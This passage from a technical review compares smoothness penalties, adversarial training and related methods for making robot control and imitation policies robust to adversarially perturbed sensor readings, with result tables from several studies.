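| Hopper (0.075) | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid (0.075) | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 | 6,401 | 4,690 |

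Under attack, the ordinary policies kept 17% to 23% of their return. With the Langevin penalty, Hopper kept 40%, Walker2d 50% and Humanoid 92%. The penalised humanoid scored more under attack than the ordinary one did with perfect sensors. The penalty roughly doubled Hopper's return under attack, but Hopper still lost more than half of the return it got without an attack.

Testing with random noise would not have revealed the problem. Random errors of the same size reduced the ordinary hopper policy's return by 8% and the ordinary walker policy's by 3%, and the ordinary humanoid policy scored slightly higher with noise than without. In all nine rows of results for ordinary and penalised policies, the strongest attack was one designed to lower the return.

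The averages also don't show how the penalised policies fail. Under its strongest attack, the ordinary walker's return varied little between episodes, with a standard deviation of 54. For the Langevin walker, the standard deviation was 1,205, about half of its average return. The attack appears to defeat the ordinary walker nearly every time, but the penalised one only in some episodes.

The Langevin policies did better under attack than the convex ones on all three robots, which is surprising because the convex method computes a stronger penalty. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports an error in the released code of the Langevin search that may be relevant. The code scales the noise down too far, so early in training, when the radius is close to zero, the search hardly leaves the true state, where the gradient is zero.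 If the 2020 Langevin policies were trained with that code, they had much less smoothing in early training than the method prescribes. This may be why they did well, since a policy needs sharp responses to learn a gait, but nobody has tested this directly.

For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues trained each method 11 times with identical settings and reported the policy with the median return under the strongest attack on it.

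| Robot (radius) | Ordinary DDPG: no attack | Ordinary DDPG: strongest attack | Langevin: no attack | Langevin: strongest attack | Convex: no attack | Convex: strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (0.2) | 1,487 | 142 | 2,186 | 2,007 | 2,254 | 1,820 |
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,302 | 606 | 3,068 | 1,609 | 3,128 | 1,202 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 1,870 | 790 | 3,318 | 1,210 | 4,540 | 1,986 |
| Inverted pendulum (0.3) | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 423 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
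| Reacher arm (1.5) | −4.4 | −27.9 | −5.4 | −12.1 | −5.2 | −12.4 |

The effect was largest on Ant, where the ordinary policy lost 90% of its return under attack and the Langevin policy lost 8%. Neither way of computing the penalty was consistently better. The convex version kept a perfect score on the pendulum, while the Langevin version lost more than half of its score. The Langevin version did better on Ant and Hopper.

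### Why did some policies improve with perfect sensors?

If training always found the best policy that a network can represent, a penalty could only lower the return with perfect sensors or leave it unchanged. Any real improvement therefore means that ordinary training had missed the best policy, and that the penalty happened to lead training to one with a higher return.

Shen and colleagues argue that the penalty helps because a large network can represent a huge number of policies, most of them jagged. Restricting the search to smooth policies leaves fewer bad candidates, so the robot needs less experience to find a good one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the benefit appears on robots with many inputs, which are hard to train. Their results fit this loosely. The improvement was 21% to 26% on Humanoid and about 50% on Ant, which has 111 inputs. But the walker trained with DDPG improved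 the most with only 17 inputs, and the hopper's return rose with PPO and fell slightly with DDPG.

The humanoid's improvement may come partly from falling less often. The ordinary policy averaged 5,271 without attack, with a standard deviation of 1,074 between episodes. Under random noise it averaged 5,648, with a standard deviation of 87. Noise is unlikely to help a robot walk, so a few early falls probably lowered the average in the 50 episodes without attack. Measured against 5,648, the Langevin humanoid's advantage shrinks from 26% to 17%.

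On Walker2d with PPO, the Langevin policy scored 6% above ordinary training and the convex policy 3% below it, although both were trained with the same penalty. Differences this small could come from the random start of each run. There is therefore better evidence that the penalty does little harm to performance on these robots than that it improves it.

### The spread between runs

Two PPO runs with identical settings can produce policies of very different quality, because the starting weights and the actions drawn during training are random. Each row of Zhang and colleagues' PPO table describes one policy, and its standard deviation covers only differences between episodes. To compare runs, they trained ordinary and penalised PPO at least 15 times per robot and attacked every policy. Under the strongest attack, the penalised policies had higher returns than the ordinary ones at the median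 and the 25th and 75th percentiles. This is stronger evidence than any single row because it doesn't depend on which policy the researchers picked.

For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues reported the policy with the median return under attack. This supports a claim about a typical training run, though about half of all runs would turn out worse. The same policy's return without attack need not be typical, because the policy was not chosen by that measure. The ordinary DDPG walker's return of 1,870 without attack, with a standard deviation of 1,418 between episodes, may be unusually low by chance, so the apparent rise to 4,540 could overstate the penalty's benefit.

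Reporting the best policy instead shows what a developer could get by training many policies and keeping one. With 11 runs whose scores follow a bell curve, the best is typically about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so a method with erratic results looks better than a reliable one with the same average. A policy picked for its return under attack may also have only been lucky against those attacks, so it needs a second test against attackers that weren't used to choose it.

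### Against the attackers of 2026

Attacks on robot policies have improved since 2020. Newer ones use reinforcement learning to train a second policy solely to feed the robot readings that lower its return. Their strength depends heavily on training settings such as learning rates. Andam and colleagues trained six kinds of defended policy and attacked each with the same 432 settings of one such attack. The most damaging settings were mostly different for each policy. An evaluation that reuses a few settings can therefore make a policy look safe only because the attack was poorly tuned to it.

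Andam and colleagues re-implemented the penalty in PPO, trained new policies in the current version of the simulator and attacked each policy with 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to about 200 in earlier work. The attackers covered 776 settings from three families of attack, with three random seeds per setting. The team ran 1,000 episodes per attack and reported the most damaging attacker.

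| Robot (radius) | No attack | Strongest of 2,328 attackers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 4,903 | 3,796 | 77% |
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,555 | 1,129 | 32% |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 6,129 | 401 | 7% |

Hopper's result is only a little below its 2020 results of 1,224 and 1,403, while Walker2d's is a fifth or less of its 2020 results of 2,076 and 2,468. These are new policies in a newer simulator, so better attackers don't explain all of the difference. We also can't tell from the table how much the penalty helped, because Andam and colleagues did not attack an ordinary PPO policy.

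The walker's collapse comes from a small minority of attackers. The policy from Andam and colleagues' new method had a higher minimum than the penalised walker, but the penalised walker did better when they averaged over more than the worst 2% of attackers (about 47). Tests can easily miss such failures. If one attacker in a hundred can defeat a policy, a test with 30 attackers has a 74% chance of including no such attacker, and a test with 200 still has a 13% chance.

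The retest may also have used too weak a penalty. Andam and colleagues tried weights from 0.001 to 0.1, while Zhang and colleagues went up to 1, although the two implementations may scale the penalty differently. Andam and colleagues kept only settings that did well with perfect sensors, which also favours weak penalties. The 401 is the best result under attack among the walkers that passed this screening.

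Andam and colleagues combined the penalty with two newer training methods in a companion paper, which reports the same figures for the penalty alone. Radial trains the policy with its ordinary loss, computed from the action probabilities that an attacker would cause. WocaR-RL trains an extra critic to estimate the return under attack and rewards actions with high estimates. The table gives each policy's return under its strongest attacker.

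| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone, fixed weight | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| Penalty alone, weight adjusted in training | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| Radial with penalty | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL with penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |

Adding the penalty raised the worst return in all six comparisons, often by thousands, which is the best recent evidence that it still helps. It sometimes lowered the return with perfect sensors. For example, the WocaR-RL walker's return fell from 6,403 to 4,800. Hopper remained vulnerable, and no method in either paper kept its return above 1,569 under attack.

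The walker's worst return is almost ten times as high in the second row as in the first, but the two rows differ in more than the weight. In the second row, training raises the weight while the theoretical bound on lost return exceeds a chosen fraction of the current return, and lowers it otherwise. It also applies the full radius from the start, whereas training for the fixed-weight policies raised the radius gradually from zero. The method also rescales the penalty's gradient to match the size of the reward's gradient before applying the weight.

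The rescaling or the full radius may matter more than the adjustment. If the discount is 0.99, the bound can fall below 20% of the return only when the total variation is under 0.001. That would take a policy far steadier than those whose sensitivity Zhang and colleagues certified, so the weight would spend most of training at its preset ceiling. But the choice of fraction affected the results. Under one family of attacks, the walker scored 4,858 with 10% and 1,679 with 50%. Either the weight responded to the bound, or separate training runs differ by that much.

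On HalfCheetah, the penalty raised training time from about 1.2 hours to 2.2, and the adjusted weight raised it to 2.5. The same three researchers wrote both 2026 papers, and they were also proposing methods meant to beat the penalty. They tuned the penalty's settings by grid search, which makes a weak baseline less likely, but no other group has repeated the test yet.

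## What does the penalty do for policies that copy computed trajectories?

Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that the output-change penalty more than halved the final positioning error of a simulated robot arm that learned from computed movements, but they tested their policies only with random errors. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked imitation policies for walking robots with deliberately chosen errors and found that the penalty gave almost no protection. Smoothness alone also doesn't stop a policy from drifting away from the movements it copies.

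### Why replace the optimiser with a network?

Trajectory optimisation chooses a whole movement at once. For the three-joint arm, a movement has 300 steps with three torques each, so the computer searches for the 900 torques with the lowest total cost. Each step's cost is a weighted sum of the squared distance from the goal and the squared torque. The arm's equations of motion determine how the torques move it.

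For the arms, Zhao and colleagues use differential dynamic programming. It starts from a guess at the torques and simulates the movement. Then it works backwards from the last step, calculating how each torque should change if all the later ones respond in the best way. It simulates the improved torques and repeats the process until the movement stops improving. It also produces a gain matrix for each step, which gives the right change in torque for a small deviation from the path.

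An optimised trajectory applies only near its own path, and computing a new one takes too long while the arm is moving. Constraints such as motor limits or obstacles make this problem worse, according to *Enforcing the consensus between Trajectory Optimization and Policy Learning* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2022). The three-joint movements last about three seconds, with a hundredth of a second for each command. The network that replaces the optimiser needs only about 5,000 multiplications per command and accepts any starting position and goal.

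### Making the optimiser and the network agree

A network may be unable to reproduce some of the computed trajectories, and the penalty makes this more likely because it flattens the policy. Zhao and colleagues' method, VERONICA, therefore adjusts the trajectories as well as the network. With $X$ and $U$ the states and torques of all $N$ trajectories and $W$ the network's weights, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(X_i, U_i) + Q(X, U, W) + \lambda R(X, W),$$

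where $L$ is the cost of a trajectory, $Q$ is the imitation loss and $R$ is the output-change penalty averaged over the trajectories. Every trajectory must obey the equations of motion.

Solving for everything at once would be very hard, so VERONICA uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem into parts that share variables. It keeps two versions of every trajectory, one for the optimiser and one for the network, and repeats four steps:

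1. The optimiser recomputes each trajectory. Its objective now includes an extra cost for straying from the network's version. In the first round this extra cost is zero.
2. The network trains on its own version of the trajectories, with the imitation loss and the penalty.
3. The computer moves the network's version of each trajectory to a compromise between the network's torques and the optimiser's trajectory.
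4. It adds the remaining gap between the two versions to a running total, which shifts the targets in the next round. A gap that persists therefore has a growing effect.

The optimiser can treat each trajectory separately in step 1, so the work is easy to split among many processors. Zhao and colleagues stop when the imitation loss no longer falls, after 5 to 15 rounds. On the arm, most of the drop came in the first two rounds.

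A small example shows what the optimiser can gain from adapting. Suppose the policy must output the same torque $w$ in two different states. For a torque $u$, the objective to minimise is $3(u-1)^2$ in the first state and $(u-3)^2$ in the second, so the best torques are 1 and 3.

| Method | Torque $w$ | Cost of running the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the best torques | 2 | 4 |
| Minimise cost plus squared imitation error | 1.8 | 3.36 |
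| Require exact agreement | 1.5 | 3 |

Plain copying treats an error of 1 as equally bad in both states, although it does three times as much harm in the first. The joint objective accounts for part of this difference, but its optimiser produces torques of 1.2 and 2.4, which the policy cannot output. Le Lidec and colleagues criticise an earlier ADMM method by Mordatch and Todorov for this kind of partial agreement between trajectory and policy, which shifts the solution away from the best one. Their version requires exact agreement. VERONICA is closely related to Mordatch and Todorov's method and also uses a squared imitation error.

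Two details make it unclear how much VERONICA's trajectories adapt. The printed objective divides the imitation loss, but not the trajectory cost, by the number of trajectories. With 5,000 trajectories and the published torque setting, step 3 would then move a torque only 0.04% of the way towards the network's output, compared with two thirds of the way without the division. Step 3 also leaves out the penalty, although the penalty depends on the states in the trajectories. Zhao and colleagues did not test a network that simply copies the first round's trajectories, so their results don't show how much the repeated rounds contribute.

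### Results on the three-joint arm

Zhao and colleagues simulated a Kuka arm, a common research robot with seven joints, and let three of the joints move. The training set had 5,000 trajectories. They compared the ordinary and Stackelberg versions of the penalty with training on random Gaussian input errors, and ran each policy from 100 starting positions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over the 100 runs, of the distance in metres between the arm's final position and its goal.

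| Test | Random Gaussian errors | Penalty | Penalty, Stackelberg version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.162 ± 0.051 | 0.063 ± 0.040 | 0.064 ± 0.027 |
| Sensor error up to 0.01 | 0.175 ± 0.079 | 0.071 ± 0.076 | 0.066 ± 0.024 |
| Random changes to the true state, up to 0.01 | 0.173 ± 0.076 | 0.087 ± 0.103 | 0.078 ± 0.040 |
| Each link 0.25 kg lighter | 0.214 ± 0.083 | 0.052 ± 0.033 | 0.123 ± 0.022 |

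With perfect sensors, the penalty reduced the error by 61%. The gap between the Gaussian and penalised policies was 0.099 m with perfect sensors and 0.104 m with sensor errors, so nearly all of the advantage existed even with perfect sensors. The table is therefore good evidence that the penalty made the policy more accurate, but weak evidence that it protected the arm from sensor errors of this size. An error of six centimetres would still be too large for many grasping tasks.

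In the first three rows, the averages for the two versions of the penalty differ by less than the uncertainty from having only 100 runs. The only clear difference is in the last row, where the ordinary penalty did much better. Lighter links reduced its error from 0.063 m to 0.052 m, possibly because the arm usually stopped slightly too low and a lighter arm rose closer to its goal. The Stackelberg version missed by about 0.12 m with little variation, which looks like a constant offset rather than an occasional failure.

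The evidence for the Stackelberg version comes from other tests. The ordinary penalty produced unstable movements that failed the task from 2 of the 100 starting positions, while the Stackelberg version had no failures. If both versions were equally likely to fail, both failures would fall on the ordinary one a quarter of the time. When sensor errors reached 0.05, the ordinary version's cost rose well above that of the computed trajectories, while the Stackelberg version's cost stayed close to it. Policies trained with Gaussian errors or no errors were unstable from some starting positions even with perfect sensors.

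The errors in these tests were typically larger than those in the perturbation set used for training, which had a radius of 0.005. A random error of up to 0.01 in each of the six joint readings has a typical length of 0.014. The penalty did not limit the policy's response to errors that large, so any protection against them came from the network also being smoother outside the set.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the Stackelberg version with radii of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. The best results came at 0.005 and 0.01, where the cost stayed close to that of the computed trajectories. Results declined above 0.025, but the only larger radius they tested was 0.05, so the range of good radii is known only roughly. They also tested only one arm with one penalty weight.

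### Was random noise a fair rival?

Zhao and colleagues list the settings they tried for the worst-case search but none for the Gaussian errors. If their baseline penalises output changes under random errors, its penalty is much weaker than the worst-case one at the same radius and weight, so tuning the baseline might have closed part of the gap. The standard deviations in the table cover different starting positions, not separate training runs.

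Zhao and colleagues tested every policy with uniform random noise but never with worst-case errors. These tests are weak evidence of protection against such errors, because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary walker also withstood random noise but failed under attack.

### Bigger arms, a hopper and reinforcement learning

With the Stackelberg penalty, the median error was 0.064 m for three joints, 0.123 m for five and 0.132 m for seven. Zhao and colleagues describe the increase as not significant, but the error roughly doubled from three joints to seven. The tasks also got harder, because the three-joint arm moves in a plane and the others move in three dimensions. The three-joint median equals the mean in the earlier table, so one of them is probably mislabeled.

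The seven-joint policy was trained on 25,000 trajectories of 200 steps and had lower costs than the Gaussian baseline at sensor errors of 0, 0.05 and 0.1. The comparison did not include the ordinary penalty, so only the Stackelberg version of the penalty has published results on the full arm.

The hopper is a simulated leg that touches the ground at its heel and toe. Its policy had lower costs than the computed trajectories, but the trajectories ran open loop, meaning that the simulator replayed their torques regardless of the leg's state. The simulator's physics also differed from the optimiser's model. Almost any policy that responds to its state should do better under those conditions. There was no hopper policy without the penalty, so the test doesn't show what the penalty contributed.

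Zhao and colleagues also found that VERONICA reached a lower cost than PPO on the three-joint arm. They write that PPO trained for 3 million steps, but their plot ends near 300,000, which matches the 1,000 trajectories of 300 steps that they gave VERONICA. PPO usually needs more than 300,000 steps. The step count also leaves out the simulation inside the optimiser. The optimiser has the equations of motion, while PPO learns by trial and error.

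### Imitation policies under attack

Wu and colleagues ran the missing test on other robots. They trained expert policies by reinforcement learning, recorded 100 trajectories from each and trained networks to copy them. One set of networks used the output-change penalty, with a second network proposing the worst input error. Another set used LipsNet, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network by rescaling each layer to a trainable limit. LipsNet penalises the product of these limits only when the product exceeds a chosen target.

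The table gives average returns without input errors and under the strongest attack tested. Each input could be wrong by up to 0.03, or 0.10 for the cart-pole.

| Robot | Plain imitation: no errors | Plain: strongest attack | Penalty: no errors | Penalty: strongest attack | LipsNet: no errors | LipsNet: strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,340 | 889 | 3,182 | 873 | 3,330 | 1,094 |
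| Walker2d | 4,378 | 1,394 | 4,418 | 1,379 | 4,370 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5,399 | 2,348 | 5,449 | 2,430 | 5,313 | 3,548 |
| Cart-pole | 483 | 186 | 440 | 177 | 473 | 207 |

The penalty changed these policies' return under attack by less than 5% in either direction. In reinforcement learning, it roughly doubled the hopper's return under attack and multiplied the humanoid's by five or more.

The test may have used the penalty badly. Wu and colleagues gave it the same weight of 0.1 on every robot, but the target for LipsNet ranged from 5 to 50 depending on the robot. They also kept the version of each policy that scored best without input errors, which favours policies with little smoothing.

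The failure may also come from a difference between imitation and reinforcement learning. The penalty acts only near the states in its training data. In reinforcement learning, those are the states the robot reaches, including after its own mistakes. In plain imitation, they lie along the expert's path, and an attack soon pushes the robot off it. LipsNet limits steepness in every state, which would explain why it helped more. Retraining the penalised policies with several weights, and with extra states away from the expert's path, would distinguish the two explanations.

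Wu and colleagues also extend the theoretical limit on lost return to policies that output a single action. Their theorem assumes that a slightly different action only slightly changes the probabilities of the next states. In a simulator without randomness, even slightly different torques lead with certainty to different next states, so the assumption fails and the theorem gives no useful limit for their simulated walkers.

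### Copying the slope as well as the torque

The penalty pushes the policy's slopes towards zero, but the trajectory optimiser also computes what those slopes should be, in the form of gain matrices. Sobolev training teaches the network to match these gains as well as the torques. In the one-input example from earlier, the penalty lowers the gain below that of the training examples, while a term that matches the gains leaves it unchanged. The difference matters most for a robot that would fall without constant correction.

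Zhao and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because computing the network's full table of slopes at every trajectory point takes too long. Le Lidec and colleagues reduce the computation by choosing one random combination of the motors at each point and matching only its slopes, which takes one extra backward pass instead of one for each motor. They trained policies for systems as complex as a UR5 robot arm in about five minutes on a laptop, but did not compare their method with the output-change penalty. Gains can be matched only when the examples come from an optimiser, because a human demonstrator supplies no gain matrices.

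### Does a smooth policy stop errors from compounding?

Zhao and colleagues say that the penalty significantly reduces compounding error. A simple case supports this claim. Suppose a robot's sideways deviation $x$ halves at each step if the motors do nothing, and the motor command $u$ adds to it, so that $x' = 0.5x + u$. If the examples never deviate sideways, the network may learn by accident to push in the direction of any deviation, with $u = x$. The deviation then grows by half at each step, and an initial error of 0.001 passes 1 after 18 steps. The penalty can easily lower this gain because doing so doesn't change how well the network fits the examples. Once the gain is below 0.5, the deviation shrinks.

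*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that smoothness does not always keep errors from growing. The paper constructs pairs of systems in which each system is stable both by itself and under its own expert's control, but each expert would destabilise the other's system. The examples don't show which of the two systems the policy will control. Doing nothing would be safe on both but would not reproduce the expert's actions. A smooth policy that matches the examples therefore makes at least one of the systems unstable, and its error grows exponentially with the number of steps. The result covers policies that output a single action and policies that add noise from the same distribution in every state, such as the Gaussian policies described earlier.

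The theorem assumes the physics is unknown during training, while VERONICA's optimiser has the equations of motion. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation works well when the expert's examples are spread widely enough around its path. Thousands of trajectories from different starting positions may provide that spread, so the arm is probably an easier case than the systems Simchowitz and colleagues constructed. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how the error grows with the length of the movement, which would have tested their claim directly.

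In a simulation of one of the hard systems, a network trained by ordinary imitation drifted far from the expert. Diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into an action over several rounds of noise removal, did better. Action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions at once and the robot carries them all out before taking a new reading, reduced the error further. Policies that acted at random or did nothing had larger errors at first than every learned policy but smaller ones by the end.

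*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives guarantees for two such remedies. It proves that, for robots that are stable by themselves, chunking limits compounding error without any change to the examples. Chunking gives the policy fewer chances to react to its own mistakes, whereas the output-change penalty makes each reaction smaller. The second remedy is to add noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the examples include recoveries from small deviations. The network then learns the right slope in those directions, where the penalty would only flatten it.

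The closest test of smoothing for diffusion policies uses a penalty on the slopes at each training state, without a search for the worst error. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) includes two such penalties as baselines for both ordinary networks and diffusion policies. Over several orders of magnitude, a larger penalty weight always led to a larger error in the robot's final state.

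## How does this differ from adversarial training of image classifiers?

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to give the right label even when somebody has altered the picture, while the output-change penalty keeps a policy's output steady whether or not that output is right. Similar label-free penalties existed for classifiers before anyone applied them to robots. The biggest difference is that a robot's actions during training affect the data it learns from. When Zhang and colleagues attacked simulated robots throughout training, the robots did not learn to walk.

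### Training against a known label

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gives the standard objective for classifiers. For a picture $x$ with label $y$ and a network with weights $\theta$, it is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where the loss $L$ is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For each picture, a search finds the alteration in the set $S$ that raises the loss most, and training then lowers the loss on the altered picture. The set $S$ stands for changes too small to alter what a person sees, usually a fixed limit on the change to each pixel.

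If training made the loss nearly zero for every alteration in $S$, no allowed attack could succeed. In practice, training falls well short of that. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network in the 2017 paper labelled 46% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack. Resisting attacks also took a much larger network than labelling unaltered pictures did.

The same objective works for imitation learning, where every state $x_i$ comes with a known action $u_i$. The loss at one state becomes

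$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|\pi(x_i+\delta)-u_i\|^2.$$

The output-change penalty uses $\pi(x_i)$ in place of $u_i$. The two differ only when the policy doesn't reproduce its example exactly, and this difference can change the trained policy.

In the earlier one-input example, the penalty lowers the policy's gain $k$ below the examples' gain $k^*$. Under adversarial training, a policy with a gain between zero and $k^*$ can miss the right action at $x$ by as much as

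$$(k^*-k)|x| + k\epsilon.$$

Lowering the gain passes on less of the input error, but it also makes the command too weak at the correct reading, and the worst error weakens it further. Lowering the gain therefore reduces the worst-case miss only in states where $\epsilon$ is larger than $|x|$. The gain that minimizes the squared worst-case miss, averaged over all states, is exactly $k^*$ as long as $\epsilon$ is below the average of $|x|$. The table assumes a penalty weight of 1 and an input $x$ with a standard normal distribution, for which the average of $|x|$ is about 0.80.

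| Radius $\epsilon$ | Gain after training with the penalty, as a share of $k^*$ | Gain after adversarial training, as a share of $k^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The penalty weakens even a correct response, while adversarial training preserves it until the errors are about as large as the signal, then removes it abruptly. Both methods lower an accidental gain on an input that never varies in the examples. The contrast will be less sharp in practice because examples contain noise and networks are not linear. It still suggests that, where the right actions are known, adversarial training may better preserve the strong response some robots need to stay upright.

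### Methods that compare a model with itself

Labels are often scarce. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced a version of adversarial training for classifiers that needs none. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, extended the method and tested it more widely. At each picture they minimise

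$$D\big[p(y\mid x,\hat\theta),\; p(y\mid x+r,\theta)\big],$$

where $p$ is the network's probability for each label, $D$ measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, and $r$ is the alteration of size at most $\epsilon$ that makes $D$ largest. The network's current output on the clean picture serves as a "virtual" label. Training can therefore include pictures that nobody has labelled, which was the method's main purpose.

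For a policy that outputs a bell curve of fixed width, the virtual adversarial training of Miyato and colleagues is the output-change penalty with the KL divergence as $D$. They justify their method with the argument from differential equations that Shen and colleagues later used for robots. Zhang and colleagues describe Shen and colleagues' method as virtual adversarial training applied to continuous actions.

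The symbol $\hat\theta$ means that the clean output is a fixed target, so the gradient passes only through the output for the altered image. In Zhao and colleagues' formula, the gradient passes through both outputs. For a linear policy with gain $k$ and error $\delta$, fixing the target adds $2k\delta x$ to the gradient. This term averages to zero if the search returns positive and negative errors equally often, but it makes individual updates noisier.

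Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. This method also compares a classifier with itself, using its outputs on original and altered pictures. (The lead author is a different Zhang from the one who led the 2020 work on robots.) They split the errors a classifier makes under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of pictures it gets wrong when they are unaltered. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, for an allowed alteration to move them across.

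For two classes, let the label $Y$ be $1$ or $-1$, and let the sign of the network's score $f(X)$ be its prediction. TRADES minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big\},$$

where $\phi$ is a loss that falls as the number inside it rises. The first term is low when the score has the same sign as the label, and the second when the altered picture's score has the same sign as the clean picture's. The structure matches the robot loss, an ordinary term plus a steadiness term, although here a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger penalty.

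TRADES labelled about 57% of pictures correctly under attacks that kept earlier defences at about 47% or below, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) puts that accuracy at 89% on CIFAR-10, against more than 96% for ordinary training.

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a known weakness of TRADES: it pulls the outputs for clean and altered images together even when the clean output is wrong. A later method, MART, treats misclassified images separately. The output-change penalty shares the weakness of TRADES, and most actions are poor early in reinforcement learning. This may be one reason Zhang and colleagues begin training with a radius of zero or without any penalty.

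### Neighbouring states need different actions

An altered picture keeps its label because $S$ is chosen to contain only changes that a person would overlook. For a robot, the same reading can come from a sensing error or a real movement. The right action stays the same in the first case but changes in the second, as in the elbow example.

This conflict already occurs in the training data. A joint turning at 1 radian per second moves 0.01 radians between two commands that are a hundredth of a second apart. Zhao and colleagues use a radius of 0.005 to 0.01, so the perturbation sets around two consecutive examples often overlap. If the right torques for the two states are $u_1$ and $u_2$, and a reading could come from either state, then any torque the policy outputs at that reading differs from $u_1$ or $u_2$ by at least half the distance between them. This unavoidable error is small when the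 two torques are close.

Two photographs from different classes are rarely so similar that a tiny alteration could turn one into the other. Zhang, Xing and colleagues construct an artificial example in which the classes are that close. The data points lie on a line divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels, and an attacker can move any point by up to $\epsilon$. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors without the attacker, but the attacker can make it misclassify every point. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without the attacker, and no classifier does better under attack.

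When the sets of possible errors around two inputs overlap, a policy that must compromise between two similar torques gets each slightly wrong, whereas a classifier that picks the wrong label is completely wrong. Overlap therefore harms a robot arm's control less than it harms classification. The harm grows where the correct action changes quickly, such as when a foot touches the ground.

### No boundary to defend

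A classifier's probability for "cat" can fall from 95% to 60% without changing its answer. Its designers only need to ensure that no allowed alteration changes the answer, and they can measure success as the share of pictures for which this holds. A torque is continuous, so every change in it changes the robot's movement a little. Researchers measure the return instead, which depends on the whole episode.

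In image classification, the inner maximisation searches for the highest loss, which is close to the harm. In robot control, a wrong torque may do no harm until many steps later, or none at all if the robot recovers, as the falling robot in the earlier example did at moderate gains. The output-change penalty uses the size of the action change as a substitute for harm because that change can be measured immediately.

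An image classifier's error rate doesn't depend on the order of the pictures. If 1% of a robot's commands are wrong, the errors could be harmless when they are spread out, or make the robot fall when they come close together. Accuracy on recorded examples is therefore a poor guide to how a robot will perform.

### Attacking a robot while it learns

Reinforcement learning provides rewards but no labels for the correct action, so the classifier objective doesn't apply directly. The simplest substitute is to corrupt the robot's sensor readings during training and let it learn from the resulting rewards. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO, corrupting the readings at either half or all of the steps. The table shows the trained policies' average return when they are not under attack.

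| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Attacks at half the training steps | Attacks at every training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 174 | 6 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | −11 | −113 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 234 | 141 |

The hopper earns about one point for each step it stays upright, so a return of 6 suggests it falls almost at once. The policies do no better under attack. The hopper trained with attacks at every step earns about 4 against the same type of attack, so unfamiliarity with correct readings doesn't explain the failure.

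The attack used in training looked for the reading with the lowest estimated value, as if the robot were really in that state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not match their setting, where the robot's true state stays the same and only its action changes. The attack was also weak against ordinary policies that had finished training. It lowered the walker's return by less than 1% and did not lower the humanoid's at all. Even so, training with it prevented both robots from learning to walk.

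Adversarial training probably works differently for robots because an attack changes the data they learn from. A classifier trains on the same pictures in every round, however badly it labels them. A hopper that falls after a few steps collects data only about falling, so it can't learn what to do in the middle of a stride. The attack also changes as the critic learns, so the same sensor reading may correspond to different true states from one round to the next.

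The penalty avoids this problem because the robot practises with correct readings. The search for bad readings happens afterwards, on the recorded states, so the robot never acts on a bad reading. This is consistent with the good returns that the penalised PPO policies earned without an attack.

With DDPG, attacks during training did less damage but still gave no protection. The hopper policy trained with attacks at every step earned 973 without an attack, compared with 3,302 for the ordinary policy, and 24 under the strongest attack, compared with 606. The results for training with attacks at half the steps are harder to trust, because the average and spread of the returns without an attack match the ordinary policy's on all five robots. This is almost certainly a copying error.

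These experiments show that one weak attack, applied directly, ruins PPO training, but they don't rule out better ways of training under attack. Pinto and colleagues, for instance, improved performance in simulation by training with learned pushes. In that method the policy receives the robot's true state, so it can learn the right response to a push, whereas a policy that receives a corrupted reading can't detect the error.

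### Games with a fixed list of moves

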